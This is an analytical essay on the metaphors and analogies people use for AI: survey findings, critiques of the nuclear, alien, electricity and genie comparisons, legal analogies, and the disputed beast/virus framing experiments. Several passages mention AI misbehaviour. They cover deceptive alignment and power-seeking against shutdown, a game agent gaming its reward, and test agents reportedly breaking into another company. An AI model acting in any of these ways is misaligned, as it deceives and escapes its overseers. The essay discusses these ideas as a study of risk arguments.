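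The study had no questions about extinction, loss of control or the pace of AI development, so it can't show which metaphors go with worry about a catastrophe. Trust is a poor measure of that worry. Marlene, the invented bookkeeper, might write that AI is like an assistant because it finishes her invoices, and say she trusts it to be accurate, but still be very concerned that AI could wipe out humanity.

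Even for trust, these are only correlations, and the distrust may come before the unflattering metaphor. The measures also overlap, since Cheng and colleagues define warmth partly as seeming trustworthy and required participants to explain their metaphor with a "because". Someone who compares AI to a wise friend because it gives very helpful advice has more or less said that she trusts it, so her answer unsurprisingly predicts trust.

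The order of the questions is another problem. Participants wrote their metaphor before they answered the questions about trust, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced the answers. A person who has just typed "grave robber" may rate AI lower than she would have otherwise. That would be an effect of having just come up with a metaphor herself. Testing whether hearing other people's wording also changes attitudes requires experiments, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines this for human-like language.

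### Do politicians and the public use different metaphors?

The *UK Compass* survey asked a similar question of a more representative sample at the end of 2025. Respondents imagined explaining AI to a friend who doesn't know much about it, including what it does and what it might mean for everyone. The researchers could code 2,758 answers. They identified metaphors with a standard procedure from linguistics, which counts a word as metaphorical if it has a more basic meaning in other contexts. They then sorted the metaphors into 22 main types, which they call frames.

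Respondents most often compared AI to a brain or body (23.8%), followed by machines (21.9%), monsters and other mythical or science-fiction images (10.8%), and fakes (8.2%). Only 6.3% of respondents described AI without a metaphor.

The researchers then coded texts such as parliamentary debates, statements by executives, industry testimony and academic writing. These speakers and writers, whom the researchers call elites, preferred quite different metaphors.

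| Frame | Public | Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Brain or body | 23.8% | 5% |
| Machine | 21.9% | 8% |
| Power and status | About 8% | 0% |
| Journey ("a path forward") | 2.3% | About 19% |
| Race | Almost none | About 6% |

War metaphors are also among the most common in British political speech, according to *UK Compass*, but they made up only 2.3% of the public's metaphors. Race metaphors made up 6% of those in the elite texts, and industry speakers used them most. But that 6% is only about 28 of 465 metaphors, and the researchers call the comparison "directional".

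*UK Compass* concludes that politicians talk about AI in language the public doesn't use, and that persuasion based on that language won't reach people. The gap in wording is large, but the two groups were doing different tasks. Respondents were explaining what AI is, which invites comparisons to brains and machines. Politicians and executives were mostly discussing what to do about AI, and nearly any policy can be described as a path or a race. If the researchers had asked the public what Britain should do about AI, more people might have talked about falling behind or taking the next step. The researchers could also have asked politicians to explain AI to a friend. Because the study did neither, it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the difference in task.

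People can also understand a metaphor, and perhaps be influenced by it, without using it themselves. Few people would describe a recession as a storm if asked what a recession is, but most people know what a finance minister means by "weathering" one.

People who work in AI disagree about what it is in much the same way as the public. *Method, Mind, and Morality* draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and identifies a debate over whether AI is a conventional software tool or something closer to a human coworker or companion. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain why people compare AI to brains and machines.

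### When is a word a metaphor?

*UK Compass* counts many statements as metaphors even though the speaker may have meant them literally. One respondent said that AI is high-performance computing with complex algorithms and that "there is no such thing as Artificial Intelligence". *UK Compass* gives this as an example of the machine frame, but it is a literal description of AI. Another respondent mentioned "fake news and doctored pictures", which *UK Compass* treats as a comparison of AI to something fake. That person was probably naming things that people make with AI.

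Their animal frame (4.2%) has a similar problem. It includes answers that describe AI as "fed" with information. From this, the researchers infer that Pragmatic Sceptics, who used the frame most (10%), see AI as a creature that could bite and therefore want a regulator to handle it. But programmers have talked about feeding data into computers for decades, and few were thinking of animals. As with Lakoff and Johnson's linguistic examples, the wording is only weak evidence of what a speaker is thinking. The *UK Compass* methods section also reports no check of whether a second person would sort the answers the same way.

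Some of the group differences still fit other evidence. Women used more mythical images than men (12.4% vs. 9.1%) and fewer machine images. In Cheng and colleagues' study, women were also more likely than men to mention genies and robots. People aged 55 and over were about 3.6 times as likely as 18- to 24-year-olds to describe AI as fake (14.9% vs. 4.1%).

Unlike Cheng and colleagues' study, *UK Compass* can relate people's metaphors to their worry about AI. Frightening images and worry go together to some extent, but plenty of people have one without the other. Alarmed Populists, 97% of whom are concerned about AI, used mythical images the most (18%), and the mostly unworried Market Optimists used them much less (6%). But at least three-quarters of Alarmed Populists were worried without using such an image. Most Disengaged Traditionalists are concerned too, and their answers stand out for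 describing AI as fake (15%). Ethnic minority respondents used slightly more mythical images than White respondents, although they are more excited about AI.

### Where do the frightening images come from?

Stories about creations that turn on their makers are much older than computers. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life with sacred words, and in some versions it becomes dangerous and he has to destroy it. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist abandons the creature he has made, and it kills people he loves. He later refuses to make a companion for it, partly because he fears the pair's descendants would threaten humanity. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" for artificial workers, who revolt and kill almost everyone. In the film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network decides all people are a threat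 and starts a nuclear war.

Some people still compare AI to the golem or the Terminator. One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study called the golem an extremely accurate comparison because it has no will of its own but will still "inevitably turn on its creator". Other participants mentioned the Terminator, as did a respondent in the *UK Compass* survey.

Researchers have long suspected that fiction shapes how people see AI. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* examines the limitations of common fictional and factual stories about AI and suggests how scientists and journalists might move beyond them. But its findings come from discussions, so they can't show how much the stories influence the public.

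There is little survey evidence on this. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of 1,078 people in the UK, 622 of whom described AI in their own words. A quarter of those 622 mentioned robots, but only 14, about 2%, mentioned fiction. Six named the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues consider these numbers too small to support any conclusion. People could also have picked up an image from a film without naming it. Films usually give AI a body, which may be one reason so many respondents thought of robots, though robotics and AI also overlap in reality.

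Cave and colleagues also presented respondents with eight predictions about AI. One was that AI might make computers more powerful than people, which is the premise of many films. Forty-four percent of respondents had heard this prediction, and 45% were concerned about it. More had heard that AI might make us too reliant on machines and replace humans in jobs and relationships (55%), and more were concerned about that (51%). The survey asked whether people had come across each idea "in the media or in conversation", so a respondent who had heard of an AI takeover might have learned of it from a film, a newspaper or a relative.

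Asking people which films they have seen wouldn't show whether films influence their opinions of AI either. Science-fiction fans probably differ from other people in their interest in technology, which might affect their opinions regardless of the films. A better test would be to show *The Terminator* to a random half of a group and a film without AI to the rest, then ask everyone about AI a few weeks later. Even this would probably underestimate the influence of fiction, because it is hard to find adults who have never seen a film about a dangerous machine.

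## What do the analogies used in the AI debate imply, and where do they fail?

Researchers, executives and politicians offer some comparisons as reasons for what they believe about AI, though few people would cite the golem or the Terminator as evidence. Governments have long argued by analogy. In 1965, according to a Rockefeller Foundation essay on AI metaphors, Lyndon Johnson's administration argued over whether Vietnam was more like Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler, or more like Korea. People can accept a bad comparison or reject a good one, so the arguments are worth judging separately from their effect on audiences.

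### How does an analogy support a conclusion?

The psychologist Dedre Gentner described this kind of reasoning in her structure-mapping theory (1983). One of her examples compares an atom to the solar system. People match the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. They then carry over the relations between the objects and ignore features of the individual objects, such as the sun's heat and yellow color. The sun attracts the planets and is far heavier than they are, which is why they revolve around it. Gentner argued that people prefer to carry over connected relations like these, in which one thing causes another, rather than isolated facts.

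An analogy leads to a new conclusion when someone uses what they know about one thing to fill a gap in what they know about another. Someone who compares an atom to the solar system, and knows that the nucleus is heavy and attracts electrons, may infer that the electrons revolve around it as planets revolve around the sun. This is only correct if the same causes have the same result inside an atom, and they don't quite. According to classical physics, a charged particle moving in a circle gives off energy, so an orbiting electron would spiral into the nucleus almost at once. Physicists gave up the picture of electrons as tiny planets, though it is still a decent way to show beginners where most of an atom's mass is.

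Judging an analogy about AI requires identifying what caused the outcome in the familiar case and checking whether the same cause is present in AI. Counting similarities doesn't help much. A kitchen knife looks less like a gun than a water pistol does, but the knife, like the gun, can seriously injure someone.

### Nuclear weapons

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates have all compared AI to nuclear technology, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. People draw different conclusions from this analogy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that everyone would lose if AI took over, just as everyone would lose a nuclear war. If so, rival governments have a reason to cooperate. Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an international agency on the scale of the International Atomic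 Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear facilities. Others favour nonproliferation, which would limit how many countries or companies can have the most powerful systems.

Nonproliferation is attractive partly because it has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, once expected that eight more countries might have them by 1973, including Sweden, Australia and Japan, and that many others would follow as costs fell. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union then quietly worked together to prevent this, which led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. As far as anyone knows, only four of the eight built nuclear weapons (China, India, Israel and South Africa), and South Africa later gave them up.

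The scarcity of the material made nuclear weapons much easier to control. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and bomb makers typically want about 90%. Reaching that level takes large, specialised plants. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains that IAEA inspectors visit civilian power plants and research reactors to check that nobody diverts their material to military use. Inspectors can catch cheating by keeping accounts of the uranium, because any that is moved to a secret site will be missing from where it should be.

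A trained AI model is a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, consider this lack of a physical bottleneck the crucial difference between AI and nuclear weapons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that the core techniques for building AI are well known and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though nuclear weapons require a scarce material. To enforce nonproliferation for AI, they say, governments would have to restrict which models companies can release and might soon control what researchers can publish.

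Kapoor and Narayanan go too far in saying that AI has no physical bottleneck. Training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and data centers that use as much electricity as a city. Governments can count the chips and find the data centers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept US export controls on chips as a modest measure, but they expect monitoring data centers to become less practical as training gets cheaper. The comparison with uranium is therefore reasonable for training a new frontier model, which a government might be able to delay in a rival country, but poor for everything afterwards, because no government could recall a model that is already on thousands of hard drives.

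Nuclear tests are also hard to hide, because an underground explosion registers on seismometers thousands of kilometres away. But a company can train a dangerous AI model in the same kind of building it uses to recommend films, and an observer outside may see no difference. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also made the danger of nuclear weapons plain. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that no comparable event has demonstrated an existential threat from AI. It adds that historians would find it too simple to credit the shock of the bombings for world leaders' efforts to stop proliferation.

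Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still own all of them, while private companies develop most advanced AI and sell it to the public. Restrictions on owning plutonium affect few people, but strict limits on AI could affect hospitals, translators and bookkeeping software. A central objection in AI Frontiers is that the nuclear analogy puts too much emphasis on weapons and too little on prosperity, since AI is a general-purpose technology.

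These differences most weaken the case for nonproliferation, which relies on something scarce that governments can control. An inspection agency would also struggle unless its inspectors had something to count, such as chips. The differences hardly affect Hinton's point, because governments can share an interest in avoiding a disaster whether or not it involves uranium. However, his point assumes that AI could take over, which the analogy gives no reason to believe. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* also draws lessons that don't depend on uranium. It argues that past arms races show the danger of unrestrained competition, and it discusses the norms that came to stigmatise nuclear weapons. People could develop a similar taboo against some uses of AI.

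Another difference makes AI look more dangerous than the analogy suggests. A warhead stays in its silo until someone decides to launch it, and fear of retaliation discourages governments from doing so. This deterrence might not work on an AI system that acts on its own, which is the case Hinton worries about.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare accidents with civilian AI to those in nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power plants. A badly run reactor mainly harms people nearby, and public opposition to such risks held the industry back in many countries. They therefore see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by neglecting AI safety. This is a useful correction to the weapons analogy, but fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders, and software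 crosses them much more easily.

### A second species, or aliens

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said that building superhuman AI is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. He has also compared humanity's possible future to the situation of gorillas, whose survival depends on what people decide. If AI is like a more intelligent species, the danger is a permanent loss of control, and the obvious policy is not to build it until someone knows how to keep control.

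Humans became a threat to gorillas because they wanted land, timber and meat and were intelligent enough to get them. Evolution gave humans those wants, whereas developers train AI largely on human writing and keep the versions that behave as they like. The gorilla analogy therefore has to be supplemented with another reason to expect AI to seek power. Researchers who fear a takeover usually say that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve after being switched off. They may be right, but the comparison with gorillas adds little to this argument about goals.

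In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also reject ranking species and AI on a single scale of intelligence. They think power matters more, and that human power comes from technology. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but technology lets them change the planet's climate. On this view, one should compare AI with people who use AI, and such people will seldom be at a serious disadvantage. This argument is good as long as people direct the AI they use, but weaker for systems that work for days without supervision.

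The alien analogy has an advantage over comparisons with familiar things because it can express ignorance. Aliens might be friendly, hostile or uninterested in us, so people who use the analogy carefully are admitting that they don't know what AI will want. But most people know aliens from films, where they often come to exterminate us, and listeners may take away that image instead of the uncertainty.

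### Electricity and other ordinary technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor view AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, and think people can and should stay in control of it. Although they call it "normal", they say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they expect it to have profound effects on society, many of them hard to predict.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main example of how slowly a powerful technology can change an economy. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers, which took a lot of experimenting.

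Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly for similar reasons. A new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change their habits to use it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Safety concerns cause further delays. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in detecting an infection that the doctor hasn't yet found.

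If "AI as Normal Technology" is right, society has time to adapt, and the main dangers are familiar ones such as inequality and the concentration of power. The paper favours resilience, meaning measures that limit harm wherever it comes from, such as stronger cybersecurity and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It opposes nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can build or obtain powerful AI, partly because such limits would leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

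*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies". This is a fair criticism, since a technology can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. Electricity couldn't redesign a factory, but if AI can plan the new layout and train the staff, the delay may be much shorter than it was for electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles are in laws and institutions, so improving the technology won't remove them.

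Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that criminals don't have to wait for organisations to change, so their optimism about misuse depends instead on whether defenders benefit from AI as much as attackers do. Accidents during testing are harder to reconcile with their view. They state in their guide that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They could answer that an agent with a way onto the internet is effectively already deployed, and that better containment is ordinary engineering. Still, the comparison with dynamos misses this risk, because a dynamo could not break into another company during testing.

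Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong. They think this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly, which electricity never could.

### The Industrial Revolution

People compare AI to the Industrial Revolution both to warn that it will transform society and to reassure workers that new jobs will replace the old ones. *AI as Normal Technology* does both. Before industrialisation, most jobs were manual labour. Machines took over much of it, and factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI and telling it precisely what to do. They also point to the overcrowded cities, harsh working conditions and inequality that came with industrialisation. The analogy suggests that AI will cause upheaval rather than extinction, and that policies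 such as retraining and a stronger safety net would help.

The comparison with steam power is reassuring only if there is always something left that people can do better or more cheaply than machines. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that people turned to brain work when machines replaced muscle power, but that it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brain work too. A bookkeeper could stop adding up columns and start checking the software that adds them. If other software then becomes better and cheaper at checking, she will need a third kind of work, and the history of steam power doesn't guarantee that there will be one. Industrialisation eventually left horses with very little work, because tractors and trucks took it over.

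Narayanan and Kapoor reply that automated work becomes cheap, so people move to work that machines can't yet do. This describes the past well, but whether it will continue depends on how much AI will be able to do, which is the question in dispute.

Even an accurate prediction about jobs can miss most of a technology's effects. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) gives the example of human computers, people who calculated for a living. Electronic computers eliminated their jobs, but this was a tiny part of the machines' effect on work. The post argues that modern AI is a fundamentally new concept and that articles calling it "just like X" can mislead general readers.

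### The genie and the sorcerer's apprentice

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that a machine might work so fast that people wouldn't know when to turn it off until it was too late. He compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. In Goethe's version, the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, doesn't know the spell to stop it, and floods the house. In many genie stories, a wish comes true in a way the wisher hates. Both stories suggest that developers should be very careful about the goals they give AI and make sure they can stop it.

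In both the stories and the technology, an instruction can leave out something its author cares about. For instance, an AI agent in a boat-racing game never finished the race because it learned to keep earning points by circling one area and hitting the same targets. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible uses up all the world's resources, including those people need to survive.

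Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system would ever get that far. If a robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal when told to fetch paperclips quickly, its developers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The sorcerer's apprentice, by contrast, had only one broom and no chance to practise. Today's chatbots are also usually much better than genies at working out what people mean.

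However, testing only removes the faults that appear in tests. An AI system might understand perfectly what its developers intend but have a different goal, and behave well until it had enough power to pursue that goal openly. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect it. Whether they are right is a central question about AI risk, and the genie analogy doesn't help answer it, because the genie's fault is taking orders too literally, not hiding a different goal.

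### Raising a child

Some people hope that AI will turn out well if developers bring it up well. On this view, the danger is a bad upbringing, and the remedy is careful training, good examples and perhaps kind treatment. Training resembles upbringing in that feedback changes later behaviour.

But children are born with dispositions that make upbringing work, such as a tendency to become attached to the people who care for them. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son, giving both much the same upbringing. Gua learned to respond to many spoken requests but never learned to speak, and the couple ended the experiment after nine months.

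AI has a different starting point again, because a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing and picks up human concepts that Gua never could. It may still not care about people, since a system can describe kindness accurately without being kind. Developers have some advantages over parents. They can copy a model, test it thousands of times and look directly at the numbers that determine its behaviour, although they understand only some of what they see. But their mistakes can also do more harm, because a company can run millions of copies of a badly trained model, while a badly raised child is one person whom others can usually restrain.

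### Should people stop arguing by analogy?

In 2024, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued against analogies for AI in general, saying that people often mistake them for arguments about AI risk and that speakers often intend them that way. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had said in an interview that training AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off your face as an adult. The comparison gives listeners a detailed picture of how AI will behave. That picture feels like a model, but Barnett says there is often no credible model behind it.

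Barnett also objects that people choose the analogies that suit them. He asks why they compare AI to a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee analogy illustrates that a well-treated creature could turn on its owner, but it doesn't show that AI probably will. He makes the same complaint about the analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet humans invented contraception, so some researchers conclude that AI may likewise pursue goals its developers never intended. Barnett suggests that learning within a single human lifetime is at least as good a comparison, because people keep learning from rewards as their circumstances change.

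Barnett would mostly replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. He accepts analogies as explanations and illustrations, but he thinks they are weak evidence unless someone looks for all the relevant cases instead of picking a favourite.

It is hard to decide which cases are relevant, though. Suppose someone uses animals to estimate how likely developers are to produce a well-behaved AI. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large wild plant-eating mammals, of which people had domesticated 14, which would put the estimate at about 9%. But those species were wild, whereas developers select AI for good behaviour. Most animals that people have bred in this way for centuries are fairly safe to live with, so counting only them could put the estimate at nearly 100%. That count, however, would leave out every species that people tried to tame and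 gave up on.

Barnett's critics replied that nobody can think about a technology that doesn't exist yet without comparing it to something. They said his description of future AIs as "born directly into our society" was reassuring only because it made readers think of children. Barnett answered that the passage was deliberately evocative and not meant as an argument. His critics still have a point, because his forecast extrapolates from current AI and so assumes that future systems will resemble today's. An openly stated analogy at least lets people see the assumption and dispute it.

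Analogies can also refute claims that something is impossible. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. This case disproves the claim that tools never get out of their makers' control, whether or not Morris's program resembles modern AI in other ways. It provides almost no evidence of how often tools will get out of control.

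Analogies can also suggest hypotheses. Some people compare aligning AI with human goals to steering a rocket, where a small error early on can lead to a large miss. Researchers can check whether small errors in training grow over time as steering errors do, but the comparison itself can't show that developers will fail.

Barnett is right that a vivid comparison can't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and most of the examples he criticises are weak evidence of that likelihood. But this is a reason to explain what an analogy is meant to show, not to avoid analogies. Cotra's chimpanzee analogy would be unobjectionable with an added sentence saying that it shows something is possible, not how likely it is.

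### When an analogy becomes law

Lawyers could hardly follow Barnett's advice, because judges, especially in common-law countries, often decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) lists 55 analogies for AI and the policies they tend to suggest. The analogies include a brain, a slave, an alien, a pollutant, a judge and "autocomplete on steroids". His examples from internet policy include four metaphors for data, each of which favours different rules.

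| Data as | What the metaphor emphasises | What it suggests for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | A valuable commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it | Countries should compete for it; how companies obtained it matters less |
| Sunlight | A resource that is available everywhere | People should pool and share it; individual privacy matters less |
| Public utility | Infrastructure | Governments should invest in it and create institutions to look after it |
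| Labor | Something that people produce | The people who generate it should have rights over it |

Maas thinks a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises his advice that the choice between calling AI a "critical strategic asset" and a "generally enabling technology" should depend on which aspects of it one wants to regulate. This is sensible advice for choosing a label, but a prediction drawn from a metaphor can be wrong, like the prediction that electrons orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the sun.

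Some metaphors seem to have influenced institutions. For over a decade, the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea or air. According to Maas, this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. It is hard to know how much the metaphor mattered, because a country facing cyberattacks might well have set up such a command without it.

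The influence of analogies is easier to see in court, where judges have to give reasons. In the mid-2000s, US courts tended to treat search engines like newspaper editorials in cases about censorship. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different implications for whether the weapons are legal. US law protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot might share some of that protection if courts see it as a kind of search engine. If they see it as the author of its answers, it would not, and the company behind it could be liable for false statements it makes about people.

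In class actions against the makers of AI image generators, artists called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures. Critics instead compared the system to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture and keeps only the measurements. A collage may infringe copyright, while taking measurements probably doesn't. The choice between these analogies depends largely on whether the model contains copies, which experts can investigate. Image generators can reproduce a few of their training pictures almost exactly but not most of them, so neither analogy fits very well.

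## Does describing AI in different words change what people think of it?

The most famous evidence that a metaphor can change people's opinions comes from experiments about crime. In one of them, changing a single word seemed to change what people wanted a city to do about its criminals. Other researchers looked for the same effect and didn't find it. The problems raised in their dispute also come up in the newer experiments on AI, which so far suggest that a change of wording alone has little immediate effect.

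### A beast or a virus

Before testing any metaphors, *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) asked 28 people how a city should deal with a literal virus or wild beast. People who imagined a virus wanted to find its source, develop a vaccine and teach residents better hygiene. People who imagined a beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it. If people reason with metaphors, calling crime a virus should make them look for its causes, and calling it a beast should make them want to catch criminals.

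In the first experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighborhood. The other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighborhood. Both versions gave the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 a year. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two people who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and social reform (better schools, more jobs). Enforcement made up 74% of the answers after the beast version and 56% after the virus version.

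In the second experiment, 253 American adults read either a paragraph that began "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison" or the same paragraph with only "beast" changed to "virus". Again, more people suggested enforcement after reading "beast" (71%) than after reading "virus" (54%). Only 7% named the metaphor as the part of the text that had influenced them most. Most named the crime figures, which were the same in both versions.

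The word "beast" seems to affect people's answers only when it describes crime. To test whether the word alone makes people think of cages, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked another 236 people to give a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the paragraph with no metaphor in it. The two groups suggested enforcement almost equally often (64% and 65%).

The metaphor's position mattered too. In another experiment, people chose which aspect of Addison's crime problem to investigate. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40% of those who read "beast" chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of those who read "virus". When it came in the last sentence, it had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor changes how people understand what comes after it. Their paragraph made this possible by using phrases like "the city's defense systems have weakened", which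 could describe an immune system or a city wall.

They also reported that people's opinions differed more by metaphor than by political party. If that were typical, politicians could change public opinion on AI considerably through their choice of metaphor.

### Did other researchers find the same effect?

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found similar effects when people chose from a list of policies instead of writing their own. The list offered more street patrols, longer prison sentences, neighborhood watch programs with community outreach, better education, and more welfare and jobs. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) followed up with four experiments using the same list.

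Steen and colleagues made three changes. They added a version that called crime a "problem", to tell which of the two metaphors was changing people's opinions. They wrote alternative paragraphs without phrases like "defense systems", in case those phrases had strengthened the metaphor's effect. In the first two experiments, they had people rank the policies both before and after reading.

None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. The first tested 253 Dutch adults, and the others tested 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. The researchers calculated that each of the first three had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so the fourth is the most informative. In the fourth, average scores were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem", on a scale from 0 (both of a person's top choices were reform) to 2 (both were enforcement).

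Reading about crime changed people's answers, whichever word the text used. In the American experiment with a ranking before and after the text, the average score rose from 0.75 to 1.15. This may not show that the content persuaded people, because the first ranking was about crime in the ten largest US cities and the second was about Addison, where crime was soaring. A person could sensibly prefer better schools for the country and more patrols for Addison without having changed her mind.

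Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that Steen and colleagues had misclassified one policy. In 2011, people had rated neighborhood watch programs slightly closer to enforcement than to reform (59 on a scale where 100 is pure enforcement). In 2014, a new group rated them closer to reform (37). When these programs are counted as reform, people in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment who read about crime as a "beast" were 4.9 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement than those who read about it as a "virus". In a new experiment with 526 people, the gap was 5.1 points.

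The objection is reasonable, because "community outreach" doesn't sound much like enforcement. But the results now depend heavily on how a single policy is classified. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined the two experiments and kept the old classification, they found a statistically significant effect opposite to the one predicted, with "virus" making people favour enforcement more.

The results are also inconclusive under the new classification. 34.0% of people favored enforcement after reading "beast", compared with 29.6% after reading "virus". Chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points between groups of that size, and this gap is 4.4 points. The difference is statistically significant only in a model that controls for characteristics such as age, sex and politics. In that model, the estimated effect appears to come from women and is close to zero for men.

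Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment that left out the disputed policy and made 521 people choose between patrols and education. After reading "beast", 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% after "virus". The researchers found that 54.4% of all choices matched the metaphor, which was only just statistically significantly more than half. The 7.6-point gap between the two groups is slightly too small to be significant in a direct comparison, since chance could produce a gap of 8 or 9 points.

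| Year | Task | People compared | Enforcement after "beast" minus "virus" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Write a solution (several metaphors in the text) | 485 | +18 points | Thibodeau and Boroditsky |
| 2011 | Write a solution (one word differs) | 253 | +17 points | Thibodeau and Boroditsky |
| 2011 | Choose what to investigate | 178 | +18 points | Thibodeau and Boroditsky |
| 2014 | Choose a policy, neighborhood watch as enforcement | 350 | −6 points | Steen and colleagues |
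| 2015 | The same answers, neighborhood watch as reform | 350 | +5 points | Thibodeau and Boroditsky |
| 2015 | Choose a policy, neighborhood watch as reform | 526 | +5 points | Thibodeau and Boroditsky |
| 2015 | Choose between patrols and education | 521 | +8 points | Thibodeau and Boroditsky |

The metaphors probably affect opinions about crime, but much less than the first experiments suggested. In their reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky put the effect at 5 to 7 points, compared with 10 to 20 points for political party, whereas they had earlier found the metaphor's effect to be larger than party's. They add that they deliberately changed only one word, and that speakers outside the laboratory can repeat a metaphor and build on it. That is true, but people there also hear opponents use other metaphors.

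In their reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky also deny that "problem" is a neutral substitute for "beast" or "virus". They asked 248 people how severe each word made crime seem, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Beast" averaged 80, "virus" 78 and "problem" only 58, so replacing the metaphor also made crime sound less severe. "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors in severity (81), but people found it a more conventional way to talk. Any experiment that compares a metaphor with plain language has this difficulty. In experiments on the "AI race", for example, "race" sounds more urgent than "development".

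### Combining many experiments

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 91 sets of results on political topics, with 34,783 participants in total. It found that, on average, messages with a metaphor influenced people's beliefs and attitudes more than messages without one. Because a meta-analysis combines many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones, this finding depends less on the details of any one experiment. Two other meta-analyses that the paper cites, by Sopory and Dillard (2002) and Van Stee (2018), reached the same conclusion for a wider range of topics.

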